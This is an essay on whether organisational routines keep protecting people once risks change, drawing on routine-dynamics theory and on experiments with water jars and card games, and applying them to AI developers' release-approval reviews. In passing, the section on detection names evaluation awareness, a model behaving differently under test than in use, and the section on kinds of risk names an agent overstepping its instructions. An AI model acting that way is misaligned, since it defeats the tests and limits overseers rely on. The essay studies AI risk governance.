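# Whether organisational routines still work after the risks they were designed for have changed

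## Organisational routines, release approval and changing risk

An organisational routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions that several people carry out. Hiring, budgeting, landing an airliner and handing over patients at the end of a hospital shift are all routines. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, a web page for researchers and teachers, describes them as the primary means by which organisations get work done. Organisations also use routines to contain danger. Inspections, checklists, hand-offs and sign-offs let hundreds of people act together without working everything out again each time.

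When a risk changes but the routine designed for it does not, the routine may no longer protect anyone, and the organisation may be unable to revise it without losing the coordination it provides. These problems can arise in hospitals and airlines, and now also at the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their staff must decide whether outsiders may use each new model, which may be able to do things that the last one could not.

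### The idea, the performance and the document

The usual definition of a routine goes back to *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003), which divides a routine into two aspects. The ostensive aspect is people's general understanding of what ought to happen. The performative aspect is the routine as particular people carry it out on a particular occasion. Feldman and Pentland were arguing against the view that routines chiefly create inertia, the tendency to stay the same, or to change too slowly, after conditions have changed.

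People use the general idea of a routine to guide what they do, account for it afterwards and refer to it in conversation ("we did the security review on Tuesday"). Their performances in turn create, maintain or modify the general idea. If three reviews in a row skip a step, staff may stop thinking of that step as part of a review, even though nobody decided to remove it.

The written procedure is distinct from both the ostensive and performative aspects of a routine, though readers easily mistake it for the ostensive aspect. Pentland and Feldman (2005), in *Organizational routines as a unit of analysis*, warned against this with a story about a car dealership, which Matsubayashi (2025) retells in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*. A mechanic laughed about a poster on the wall, which stated that the customer is always right, as something the managers had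 put up. The poster is an artefact, and it plainly differed from the mechanic's own idea of how to deal with customers, which belongs to the ostensive aspect. A company's published safety policy is also an artefact. It may influence what staff believe and do, but someone who has read only the policy still has to find out both.

Scholars have not settled what "ostensive" means. Matsubayashi's review finds that the interpretation has shifted in stages since 2003, and that Feldman moved in 2016 to a different concept, "patterning", which starts from actions. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) accordingly describes the ostensive aspect as "enacted patterns", whereas the 2003 article described it as an "ideal or schematic form". A researcher who treats the ostensive aspect as an idea in people's heads has to interview them, while one who treats it as a pattern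 in their actions can use observation and logs. The older meaning is more useful for asking whether staff still believe that a check does something it no longer does.

Fieldwork has also weakened the idea that routines run by themselves. Feldman and colleagues describe stability as an accomplishment that takes continual effort and often some variation. For instance, intensive-care doctors handing over patients usually give information in a set order, and departing from that order can signal that a case needs a longer conversation. The handover remains the same routine even though it varies from night to night.

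### How a routine coordinates people

The coordinating role of a routine is to help people predict one another, reach a shared understanding, and settle who is responsible for hand-offs and decisions. *Organizational Routines as Sources of Connections and Understandings* (Feldman and Rafaeli, 2002) illustrates each of these well, mostly with examples from other people's field studies. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how routines might coordinate people but does not measure how much they do.

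Aircraft carrier launches depend on predictability. A pilot waiting for launch has the engines at full power. If someone on deck signals him to reduce power, he waits until a person stands in front of the aircraft, directly over the catapult, and repeats the signal. Before that, he cannot be reasonably sure that the crew will not fire the catapult and throw an underpowered aircraft into the sea. The routine lets him predict what the crew will do, even if he does not know or like the person signalling.

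Feldman and Rafaeli distinguish between a shared understanding of what to do on a particular occasion and a shared understanding of why anyone does it at all. The second limits the changes that people can imagine making. Staff at the Port Authority of New York had routines for removing homeless people from its buildings. After managers brought social workers into those decisions, staff came to see the organisation's purpose so differently that managers began to worry about drifting away from transport. By the same reasoning, a team that understands a safety review as a check on what customers might do with a product may never think of applying it to what colleagues do with it.

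During a plane's descent, one pilot controls the aircraft and gives almost all his visual attention to the ground. The other talks to air traffic control, runs the checklists, works out the landing speeds, says them aloud and marks them on a dial that both can see. Because these responsibilities are already settled, the pilots don't have to negotiate who does what when they have the least attention to spare. The marks on the dial also let each pilot check the other.

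### Release approval as a routine

A release-approval procedure is the sequence of tests, reviews and decisions that an AI model must pass before outsiders may use it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use the term "deployment decision protocol" for much the same thing: what determines whether, how and under what conditions a developer makes a system available. Companies differ in the details, but a generic version runs like this:

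1. A trigger starts the process. The developer has finished training a model, or an existing model has become markedly more capable.
2. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, run tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
3. Someone compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.
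4. Reviewers judge whether the safeguards (refusals, monitoring, protection against theft of the model) are good enough for that level.
5. Safety staff and other advisers give their opinion. They may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
6. Executives decide to release the model, to release it with restrictions, or to hold it back.

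Under risk-management standards, a developer should reassess the risk after adding safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, Ziosi and colleagues explain, the developer should add more safeguards, halt the release, or recall a model already in use.

Release approval has all the elements of a routine. The steps recur with each model, people inside the company can recognise "the review", and each person's work depends on somebody else's. The testers need the finished model, the advisers need the test results, and the executives need the advice. The hand-offs can be quite exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy under which a report on a model's capabilities goes to the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer". If those two decide to proceed, they share the decision and the report with the board and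 a separate trust before doing so.

Release approval can count as a routine even if a company releases few models and no two reviews are alike, because the definition requires a recognisable pattern but not identical repetition. Feldman and colleagues accept that some of the routines in their field are "not very routine", citing technology development in an AI research laboratory as one example. But when releases are few, staff get few chances to learn whether the procedure works.

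A release approval also has a document, an idea and performances. The document is the published policy, which is the part outsiders mostly see. The idea is what the company's staff think the review is for, and a performance is what the testers and executives did with one model in one week.

### Two senses of "effective"

A safety routine can be effective in two senses. It may fulfil its coordinating role, and it may have a protective effect, meaning that it reduces the harm it exists to prevent. A routine can do one without the other. For example, a release review might finish on schedule, with every report complete and everybody clear about who decides, but approve the models its designers wanted to stop, while a quarrelsome, disorganised review might block them.

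Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, draw a similar distinction for workplaces in general. They use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work may help prevent injury, but that this is only part of its purpose. They regard it as primarily a performance, in a sense closer to display than to the performative aspect. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) gives the idea some support. The safety professionals it studied concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and often could not say what objective a task served. A study of this type can show people losing sight of an aim, but it cannot measure how many injuries their work still prevented.

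The gap is hard to notice from inside the organisation. If a report arrives late or nobody knows who signs, a colleague complains the same day. But if a test has stopped detecting what it used to detect, nobody notices until a harm occurs, and perhaps not even then, if the harm isn't traced back to the test. Safety cases can have the same problem. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on them may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out unknown risks.

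Several mechanisms might keep a routine going after the risks it was designed for have changed. People may carry out the steps without considering whether they fit the present situation (mindless performance). They may keep using an inferior procedure they know well because a better one does worse at first (a competency trap). Or the routine may be part of a truce between groups with conflicting interests, none of which wants to reopen the settlement. Organisations can counter these mechanisms with a metaroutine, which is a routine for changing other routines, such as a yearly review of all safety procedures. They can also set a revision trigger, an event or date fixed in advance that obliges them to reconsider a procedure.

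### Four ways a risk can change

"The risk has changed" can mean at least four things, which airport screening illustrates. The risk can change in size, if more passengers carry weapons or the weapons are more destructive. It can change in kind, if the threat shifts from guns to something other than a weapon, such as an infectious disease. The harm can arise at a different stage, if an attacker strikes the queue in front of the checkpoint. Or the danger can stay the same but become harder to detect, if weapons appear that the scanner cannot see.

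For AI models, the *size* of a risk covers both how many models are dangerous and how much damage one of them could do. An increase in a familiar risk is the easiest change to adapt an existing procedure to, because the same tests still measure the right thing and the developer can tighten the threshold.

A change in the kind of risk is harder for a routine to handle. A test of whether a model can help a novice build a weapon does not measure whether the same model, acting alone as an agent, will overstep its instructions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. A new combination of model and tools can therefore introduce a harm that nobody has written a test for.

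The *stage* at which risk arises can shift to before or after release approval. Developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally, for use by their own staff and systems, before the public release that most release procedures are meant to control. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have become more open about external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment. They cite researchers who suspect that governance for decisions about internal deployment may be largely absent. Risk can also arise after approval, when someone finds a way to make a model more capable than it was when it was tested.

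*Detection* can get worse even if the model's dangerous abilities stay the same. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do (under-elicitation). A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use (evaluation awareness), which can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and users getting around safeguards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave this margin out.

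### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a share $p$ of the models reaching a developer's review are dangerous. The tests flag a dangerous model with probability $s$, the detection rate, and a harmless one with probability $f$, the false-alarm rate. The developer releases every model that the tests do not flag. The chance that an approved model is dangerous is then

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

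The top line is the share of all models that are dangerous but approved. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and approved, which gives the approval rate.

If $p$ = 2%, $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, then out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the tests miss 2 of them, while 931 of the 980 harmless ones pass. The developer approves 933 models, or 93.3%, and about 0.2% of those are dangerous. If the risk then grows to $p$ = 10% and detection falls to $s$ = 50%, with the same false-alarm rate, the tests miss 50 of the 100 dangerous models. The developer still approves 90.5% of all models, but about 5.5% of the approved models are dangerous, roughly 26 times the earlier share.

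| Per 1,000 models | Dangerous models approved | All models approved | Danger among approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 933 | 0.2% |
| Only $p$ rises to 10% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| Only $s$ falls to 50% | 10 | 941 | 1.1% |
| Both change | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |

The two middle rows show why the approval rate is uninformative. A larger number of dangerous models lowers it by setting off more alarms, while weaker tests raise it by setting off fewer. Here the two effects nearly cancel. Examining the models that the developer stops would not reveal the problem either. About 27% of them are truly dangerous at the start and about 53% are after both changes, so a manager who looked into the alarms would conclude that the tests had become more accurate. Real developers also review fewer than a thousand models, and one that reviewed ten would expect to approve about nine of them before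 or after the changes.

A safety margin would reduce the risk, but it would also reduce the number of releases. Suppose the developer lowers its threshold, so that the tests now catch 80% of dangerous models but also flag 20% of harmless ones. With $p$ still at 10%, the share of approved models that are dangerous falls to about 2.7%, and the approval rate falls to 74%. The developer loses far more releases than in any case in the table, and the risk is still more than twelve times the original one.

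If the kind of risk changes, the tests can become useless. Tests unrelated to the new danger flag dangerous models as often as harmless ones, so $s$ equals $f$ and the formula reduces to $p$. The developer still carries out a full review and approves 95% of models, but the approved models are as likely to be dangerous as untested ones.

The example is crude. It treats every model as either dangerous or harmless, and it takes $p$ and $s$ as known. A real developer can only estimate them, and learns of a missed danger only after release, if at all. The example also leaves out harm done before the review. If staff used each model internally for two months before the review, raising $s$ to 100% would stop every dangerous release but would not reduce the harm done in those two months.

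## Theories and models of why routines persist

In the worked example above, a developer's tests could become useless while its reviews carried on as before. The developer might leave the reviews alone because nobody knew the tests had stopped working. But several theories of routines imply that an organisation might keep an old procedure even if many of its staff knew it no longer worked. These theories come mostly from economics and sociology and were developed for ordinary firms rather than safety reviews, so some fit this question better than others.

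### Memory and truce

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, begin with the skills of a single person. A practised typist can type "through" without a thought but has to slow down for the same letters in reverse. She performs the sequence as a unit, each step sets off the next, and she could not fully explain how she does it. Nelson and Winter treat routines as the organisational counterpart of such skills, and claim that organisations "remember by doing". Their account runs roughly as follows:

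1. Each member can do certain tasks, and knows which signal calls for which task. The signal may be an order, a bell, a date in the calendar or a half-finished product arriving at the next bench.
2. By doing one task, a member produces the signal for somebody else's.
3. The links between signals and tasks exist mainly in people's heads, and practice keeps them there. Writing them all down would cost too much even where it was possible.
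4. The organisation gains nothing from remembering skills that the routine never calls on, so it tends to lose track of them.

Nelson and Winter describe an artificially stable organisation, in which each day repeats the one before. When conditions change, people remember the old sequence well because they have practised it, but they have no memory of the new one. A new written procedure supplies only a small part of what they lack, because they also have to learn which signals to react to. In a release review, for example, testers begin when a finished model arrives. If the harm moves to internal deployment, before any model counts as finished, the testers receive no signal to begin, however well they know their jobs.

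Nelson and Winter add that this account does not neatly fit organisations whose main business is producing change, such as research laboratories. AI developers are partly organisations of that kind, but a company can do novel research and still run its approvals by routine.

Nelson and Winter argue that a routine is also a truce between members of an organisation who want different things. This explains why people are willing to perform a routine, whereas memory explains only why they are able to. Suppose that a company's safety and product teams once fought over how long a review may take, settled on three weeks, and came to treat that as normal. If the risk then changes and somebody proposes a fourth week, the product team may see even a purely technical proposal as reopening the dispute, and ask for something in return. The safety team may avoid raising the subject for fear of ending up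 with two weeks. The three-week review can therefore survive even if nobody thinks three weeks is right. Small adjustments are more likely to succeed because they rarely disturb the settlement enough to provoke a dispute.

Rewards make routines harder to change. In *Inertia and Incentives*, Henderson and Kaplan (2005) argue that an organisation building a routine learns "what should be rewarded" as much as what to do, and that the two kinds of knowledge develop together. If a company has always praised testers for finishing on time, a tester gains little by reporting that a test has stopped working. To change the routine, the company would have to change its idea of good work as well as its list of tests.

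### Selection for reliability

Feldman and Rafaeli note that Nelson and Winter also described routines as the genetic material of organisations. Hannan and Freeman, in *Structural inertia and organizational change* (1984), applied evolutionary reasoning to whole organisations. In an account of his own research, Hannan explains that they derived strong inertial pressure on an organisation's core features as a theorem from their assumptions about how selection works.

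Kelly and Amburgey (1991) start from the premise that organisations have to be reliable and accountable, meaning that they can show they acted properly. A health-care provider, for example, may need to show that its doctors kept to accepted forms of treatment. To be reliable and accountable, an organisation needs a structure that stays stable over time, which it gets by formalising its goals and standardising its work. But standardised work also creates strong pressure against change. If organisations that lack reliability and accountability fail more often, the survivors will mostly be the ones that find it hard to change.

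Changing is also dangerous in itself. During a reorganisation, an organisation gives up some of its old links between people before the new ones work, and it spends time that it could have spent on its business. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) derives the result that an organisation's chance of dying rises steadily with the time it spends reorganising. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2004) derives the result that the median level of inertia in a population of organisations rises over time if none enter from outside. Selection favours inertia more strongly where organisations are intricate and where it is hard to see how their parts affect one another.

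Hannan and Freeman define inertia as reorganising much more slowly than the environment changes, as quoted in *Mindfully performed organisational routines as a source of continuous change* (Nambudiri, Shaik and colleagues, 2019). By this definition, a developer could rewrite its release policy every year and still be inert if the models changed in important ways every three months. Hannan and Freeman also expected inertia in the rules that organisations use to switch from one routine to another. If they were right, a metaroutine such as a yearly safety review could itself be slow to change.

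This theory applies only partly to release approval. Selection favours organisations that survive, and a developer can survive, at least for some time, while its products harm other people. Selection directly rewards the ability to show customers and regulators an orderly review, which is closer to the coordinating role than to the protective effect. The theory also concerns populations in which many organisations are founded and fail. There are only a few developers of frontier models, and too few of them have failed for selection to have separated good approval procedures from bad ones. The theory's account of the danger of transition applies best, because a half-changed review may be less reliable than either the old or the new one.

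### The competency trap

In the theories so far, what people remember, each other or the cost of reorganising holds them back. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, show how an organisation can get stuck with an inferior procedure just by learning from its results. It learns which procedure to use while also learning how to use each one well. People get better at a procedure with practice, so results reflect practice as well as the procedure's quality. In a competency trap, an organisation gets good results with an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and never gets enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

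Suppose an old procedure yields 10 each time, while a new one yields 6 at first and gains 1 with each use, up to a maximum of 14.

| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New procedure | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Total gain or loss from switching | −4 | −7 | −9 | −10 | −10 | −9 | −7 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

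The new procedure matches the old one at the fifth use and does better from the sixth, but it doesn't make up for its early losses until the ninth. After that it yields 4 more than the old one every time. A manager who goes by the latest result will try it once, see 6 instead of 10, and go back to the old one. If the company tries again two years later with staff who have forgotten the first attempt, it will get 6 again and have two bad trials on record.

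Even a patient company would have done better never to switch if another change made the new procedure obsolete after eight uses. Staying with the old procedure is therefore sometimes the right decision, but an outsider can't tell whether a company has chosen to stay or is trapped. A developer that reviewed four models a year would not reach the ninth use until early in the third year, which is a long time for a test of AI models to stay relevant.

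Levitt and March name two conditions that affect how likely the trap is. One is how fast people learn within the new routine. If the new routine in the example gained 2 with each use instead of 1, it would make up its losses by the fifth use. Learning quickly which routine to use makes the trap more likely, because people give up on the new one sooner. The other condition is the size of the difference between the procedures. If a change in the risk cut the old procedure's yield from 10 to 5, the new one would be better from the first day, and there would be no trap as long as somebody noticed the drop.

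### Rare harm and weak feedback

With a safety routine, noticing is the hard part, and the rarer the harm, the less a company can learn from a clean record.

Suppose that under the old review each release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious accident, and that a better review would halve this. Over twenty releases, a company has an 82% chance of having no serious accidents under the old review and a 90% chance under the better one. A clean record is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the better review, so the company can infer almost nothing from it about which review it has. But if the better review is also slower, the company will notice that immediately.

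Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which outcomes. When times are good, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so an organisation that always succeeds tends to credit whatever routines it happened to follow. According to Levitt and March, executives are especially prone to this because companies promote people whose results were good, and those people come to overestimate how far they can control the company's risks.

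Even a failure may not convince an organisation that a routine has stopped working. Levitt and March point out that supporters of a policy tend to interpret its failure as a sign that the organisation did not pursue it vigorously enough, while opponents conclude that the policy was wrong. After an accident, supporters of the existing tests will ask for more of them. Levitt and March also observe that organisations distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. If so, staff may count a near miss as a success, although near misses are likely to be the most frequent evidence a safety routine produces.

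Levitt and March wrote about organisations in general and did not study safety routines. The argument that rare harm makes the problem worse is an inference from their account, though the inference requires little more than arithmetic.

### Mindless performance, and a defence of it

People may also fail to notice that a routine no longer fits because they are not paying attention. Nelson and Winter regard such inattention as a normal part of skill. A skilled performer chooses between many options without being aware of choosing, and attending to the details can ruin the performance. The psychologist Ellen Langer, whose work Nambudiri and colleagues summarise, took a more negative view. She argued that people rely on past distinctions and stop drawing new ones, which "prevents an awareness that things could be otherwise".

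Ashforth and Fried (1988) described mindless behaviour in organisations in terms of scripts, stored sequences of events that suit a familiar situation. A cue calls up the script, people carry out the steps, and each completed step prompts the next. Nobody compares the current situation with the one the script was for. In a release review, the words "new model" might call up the usual script even if the model differs from its predecessors in the one respect that matters.

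Levinthal and Rerup (2006) reply that attention takes effort and that people can attend to one thing because they do other things by habit. The landing pilot in the previous section, for example, can watch the ground because the calls and checklists run in a settled order. Levinthal and Rerup prefer to call habitual behaviour "less mindful" rather than "mindless" because, as Nambudiri and colleagues report, they think it can take considerable intelligence and sometimes gives better results. Levinthal and Rerup see mindful and less mindful action as complementary, whereas Nambudiri and colleagues treat them as opposites. They propose, but do not test, that performing even routine tasks mindfully would reduce inertia.

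Levinthal and Rerup seem right that nobody can attend to everything, and an instruction to "stay alert" at each step of a forty-step review would be useless. But they leave open where people direct the attention that habit frees. Nelson and Winter note that a skilled performer concentrates on the immediate objective. If a tester's objective has become "finish the test set", habit frees her attention for finishing it, and nobody asks whether the set still covers the danger.

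A sense of threat does not reliably lead an organisation to change its routines. Nambudiri and colleagues cite Gilbert (2005), who distinguished failure to change what a company invests in from failure to change how it works. He attributed the second partly to managers' reaction to a threat, which is to centralise authority, experiment less and concentrate on the resources they already have. An organisation that perceives a threat may therefore follow its old routines more strictly.

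### The case for continuous change

Feldman and Pentland's 2003 article is the main statement of the opposing theory. They objected that earlier writers attributed the power to act only to the people who design a routine, not to those who carry it out. Koumakhov and Daoud (2017), in *Routine and reflexivity*, reconstruct the argument before criticising it. People who perform a routine differ in what they notice, what they want and how they interpret the general idea of the routine, so their performances differ too. Some of these differences catch on and change the routine.

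For example, a tester is reviewing a model that can use a web browser, which the standard tests do not cover, so she spends an extra hour trying things out. The next tester hears about it and does the same, and after four reviews everyone regards "the browser hour" as part of the review. The routine has changed without a manager deciding to change it or an accident forcing the change. Power affects which variations catch on, because a senior tester's habit will spread more easily than a newcomer's.

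If this is how routines work, persistence needs explaining as much as change does. An unchanged policy document is also weak evidence of inertia.

Koumakhov and Daoud credit Feldman and Pentland with explaining why behaviour is flexible, but think their framework has serious faults. If "routine" covers both the rule and the action, then "performing a routine" makes no sense, because the routine already includes its performance. A more important problem is that if each person has their own reading of the routine, it isn't clear how they act together. Koumakhov and Daoud draw their own answer from the economist Herbert Simon, for whom people share a simplified model of the situation and interpret rules within it. That would allow for both flexibility and coordination. It would also explain why a routine can stay outdated even when people vary how they carry it out, because people who share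 an outdated model of the danger will vary their behaviour only within that model.

The theory gives a reason to expect routines to change but not to improve, which is a further difficulty for safety. Which variations spread depends on what people can see, and in a safety review they notice that a step is tedious much sooner than they notice that it is useful. The browser hour might spread, but so might the habit of skipping the slowest test. Weak feedback would therefore help good routines decay, whereas in the inertia theories it helps bad ones survive.

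Nambudiri and colleagues limit their account to small, incremental changes and leave abrupt ones to later research. This gap matters if a single new model can suddenly change the kind of risk an organisation faces.

### Two simulations

Miller, Pentland and Choi (2012) built a simulation in which a routine emerges from what individuals remember, so that memory and variation operate together. Hauke, Achter and Meyer (2020), in *Theory Development Via Replicated Simulations and the Added Value of Standards*, rebuilt the simulation in different software. They found that none of the 158 publications they counted as citing the original had replicated it.

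In the model, an organisation of 10, 30 or 50 simulated people faces one problem after another, each consisting of ten tasks in a fixed order. Each person can do one of the tasks and may recognise some of the others. Whoever finishes a task must pass the problem on. If they recognise the next task, they try to remember which colleague can do it; otherwise they rely on their memory of what usually comes next. If memory fails, they ask colleagues at random. The score is the total number of necessary tasks, unnecessary tasks and failed searches, so the best possible score is 10 and higher scores are worse.

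The organisation gets the same problem fifty times. Then the order of the tasks changes once, and it gets the new problem fifty times. With 30 people and medium settings, Hauke and colleagues obtained these averages over 5,000 runs:

| Problem number | 1 | 25 | 51 (order has changed) | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 88.0 | 10.3 | 58.4 | 28.6 | 23.0 |

At first the organisation needs no more than 25 problems to get close to the optimum. After the change it starts from a better position than on its first day, presumably because people still know who can do what, but it learns much more slowly. After fifty attempts it still takes more than twice the minimum.

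In another experiment, Hauke and colleagues traced this persistence to people's memory of which task usually comes next. They again gave the organisation one problem fifty times, but then gave it fifty problems that were all different. At the hundredth problem, most pairs of consecutive tasks occurred about 1% of the time, while pairs from the original sequence occurred 2% to 3% of the time. A trace of the old routine therefore remained after fifty problems in which it was no use. When every problem was different from the start, organisations did best if people remembered who could do what but not what usually came next. Remembering the usual order helps only while the order stays the same. Hauke and colleagues also report that the persistence can disappear if people recognise enough of the tasks for themselves.

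These results suggest that an organisation could revise a routine without losing all its coordination by dropping the old sequence while keeping, and even strengthening, people's knowledge of one another's skills. Practice at changing also seems to help. When the order changed ten times, with fifty problems between changes, the disruption after each change tended to shrink. Cutting staff is a more doubtful remedy. An organisation that shrank from 50 people to 10 when the change came did worst at first and best later, but it never got back to the optimum.

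Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016) argue in *Inertia in Routines* that inertia is "a hidden source of organizational variation". In a hypothetical case, a developer orders new tests and a new sign-off procedure on the same day. The tests change within a month, but the sign-off takes six. For five months the company uses an unplanned combination of new tests and old sign-off, and it may find that this works better than the plan. Without inertia, the company would have gone straight to the plan and never tried the combination. In a safety review, however, the combination might also be dangerous, and with weak feedback the company might not find out.

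A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern under stated rules, but not whether the mechanism is at work in any real organisation or how strong it is there. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their model's assumptions empirically. The replication makes it more credible that the results follow from the rules. It also showed that the original averages were less precise than they seemed, because 100 runs were too few to establish reliably which of the shrunken organisations did better after the change.

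The model is also limited as a guide to safety routines, because its score measures the effort of coordination and it doesn't include harm. A problem in the model stays open until somebody has done every task in the right order, but a real review can end with all the signatures in place and the danger undetected. Obsolete safety routines may therefore last longer in practice than in the model.

### Telling the theories apart

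All the inertia theories predict delay, so finding that a company was slow to revise its review process does not favour any one of them. They differ on what would end the delay, for example whether it would be enough to convince reviewers that one of their tests no longer detects the danger.

| If the main cause is ... | the reviewers will probably ... | and the routine will change once ... |
|---|---|---|
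| Memory | try to work differently, and slip back into the old order | they have practised the new sequence |
| A truce | agree in private and propose nothing | the groups strike a new bargain or one loses power |
| A competency trap | try a replacement and drop it after poor early results | someone protects the trial long enough |
| Mindless performance | change what they do fairly quickly | something draws their attention to the mismatch |
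| Selection for reliability | meet resistance across the company, whatever they think | newer organisations replace the older ones |
| None of these, because routines change continuously | turn out to have adapted already | no special event is necessary |

These explanations can all be true at once. Reviewers might start out inattentive, then notice the problem, and then find that changing the routine would disturb the truce. An experimenter can separate memory from inattention by telling only some participants about a change, but would find it hard to recreate a truce that took years to form, so studying truces takes fieldwork among people who have something to lose.

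The claim in the last row is the hardest to test. Feldman and Pentland allow that a routine may stay stable, so neither a changed routine nor an unchanged one refutes them. Their claim would be easier to test if it predicted that performances drift even when outside conditions and the written policy stay the same. The inertia theories give no reason to expect such drift. Testing this would require records of what reviewers actually did with successive models, which published policies do not contain.

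## Experiments on practised tasks and safety checks

An experimenter can teach people a procedure, change the task without telling them, and count how many keep using the procedure. This separates the effect of practice from the other things that might keep a routine going in a company. Most of the experiments use puzzles and card games, in which a poor procedure only wastes effort. Studies of baggage searches and operating theatres are closer to real safety work, but the danger itself rarely changes in them.

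### The water-jar problems

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). His participants had to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. In one practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the aim is to get 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it once into the 21-unit jar and twice into the 3-unit jar (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same formula solves several practice problems in a row.

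Then the participants get jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and have to measure out 20. The practised formula still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but it is much simpler to fill the first jar and pour from it once into the third. According to the usual summary of Luchins's results, about four in five of the practised participants used the long formula on problems like this, while almost none of those who had not practised did.

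Another problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Here the practised formula gives 42, and only the simple subtraction works. Many of the practised participants failed to solve it. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the problems changed. This general reminder to pay attention, which didn't identify the change, helped some of them, but others kept using the long formula.

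People who failed Luchins's last problem knew they had failed because the sum came out wrong, but there is usually no such signal when a safety check has stopped working. Luchins also tested people individually, so his results can't show what happens when two people have to abandon a procedure together.

### A card game for two

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, used a card game in which two people have to coordinate without speaking. The six cards are the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and the 2, 3 and 4 of clubs. Each player holds one card, which the other cannot see. Of the remaining four, one lies face up in a place called the target, one lies face up beside it, and two lie face down. The hand ends when the 2 of hearts is in the target.

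The two players take turns, each either swapping their own card for one on the table or passing. The "colour player" may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the "number player" only if they have the same number. In the version that Egidi and Narduzzo describe in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, the pair starts each hand with a sum of money and loses a fixed amount for every move.

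Suppose the 4 of clubs is in the target. There are two short ways to finish:

- On the *clubs route*, the colour player puts the 2 of clubs in the target, and the number player replaces it with the 2 of hearts.
- On the *hearts route*, the number player puts the 4 of hearts in the target, and the colour player replaces it with the 2 of hearts.

Which route is shorter depends on where the cards lie. The players have to choose the same one, because each route requires a different person to make the last move.

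Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs became faster and more reliable with practice, and began to repeat sequences of moves. Egidi and Narduzzo report that the median pair solved more than a quarter of its hands with a single pattern. In this pattern, both players swapped with the face-up card beside the target, the colour player then made any move, and the number player swapped with the target. Pairs that used it more often also tended to need more moves over the whole session, so their habit was quick to perform but sometimes wasted moves.

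Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stores their part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words. This supports Nelson and Winter's comparison between routines and individual skills, and it explains how people might carry a sequence over to a situation it doesn't suit.

Wollersheim and Heimeriks (2016) changed the game more drastically. After pairs had practised, the experimenters swapped the two players' roles and changed the goal card, then counted how many hands and moves each pair needed to adjust. Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) report in *Target-the-Two* that the pairs that adapted well acted more deliberately than the others.

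### Training on one kind of deal

Practice alone does not make most pairs of players rigid. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the original experiment with 32 pairs, who all played the same 40 hands in the same order. He dealt the first five hands again as hands 26 to 30, which let him compare each pair's two attempts at the same hand. The number of pairs that found an efficient solution rose from 10 to 22 on the first hand and from 4 to 18 on the third.

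Pairs could play fifteen of the hands by either the clubs route or the hearts route. Most used each about half the time, depending on which cards they could see. A few used only one route, and they made more errors than the flexible pairs. But Egidi found that practice led the flexible pairs into errors too. After a series of hands with the same card in the target, their errors rose sharply when a different card appeared there, even if the new hand was easier.

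Egidi and Narduzzo then had one group practise on deals that all favoured the clubs route and another on deals that all favoured the hearts route. Both groups went on to play the same 27 random deals. Of the 120 possible starting positions, the clubs route is shorter in 54, the hearts route is shorter in 54, and the two are equal in 12. A pair that always took the same route would therefore choose the longer one nearly half the time.

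Egidi and Narduzzo sorted 58 pairs by how they played these 27 hands:

| Way of playing | Pairs | Share of hands on the clubs route | Average moves per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the clubs route | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
| Stayed on the hearts route | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both routes in coordination | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| Stopped to help the partner find a card | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |
| Only one partner tried both routes | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |

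Every pair in the first two rows stayed on the route it had learned in training. These rows contain 27 of the 58 pairs, or 47%.

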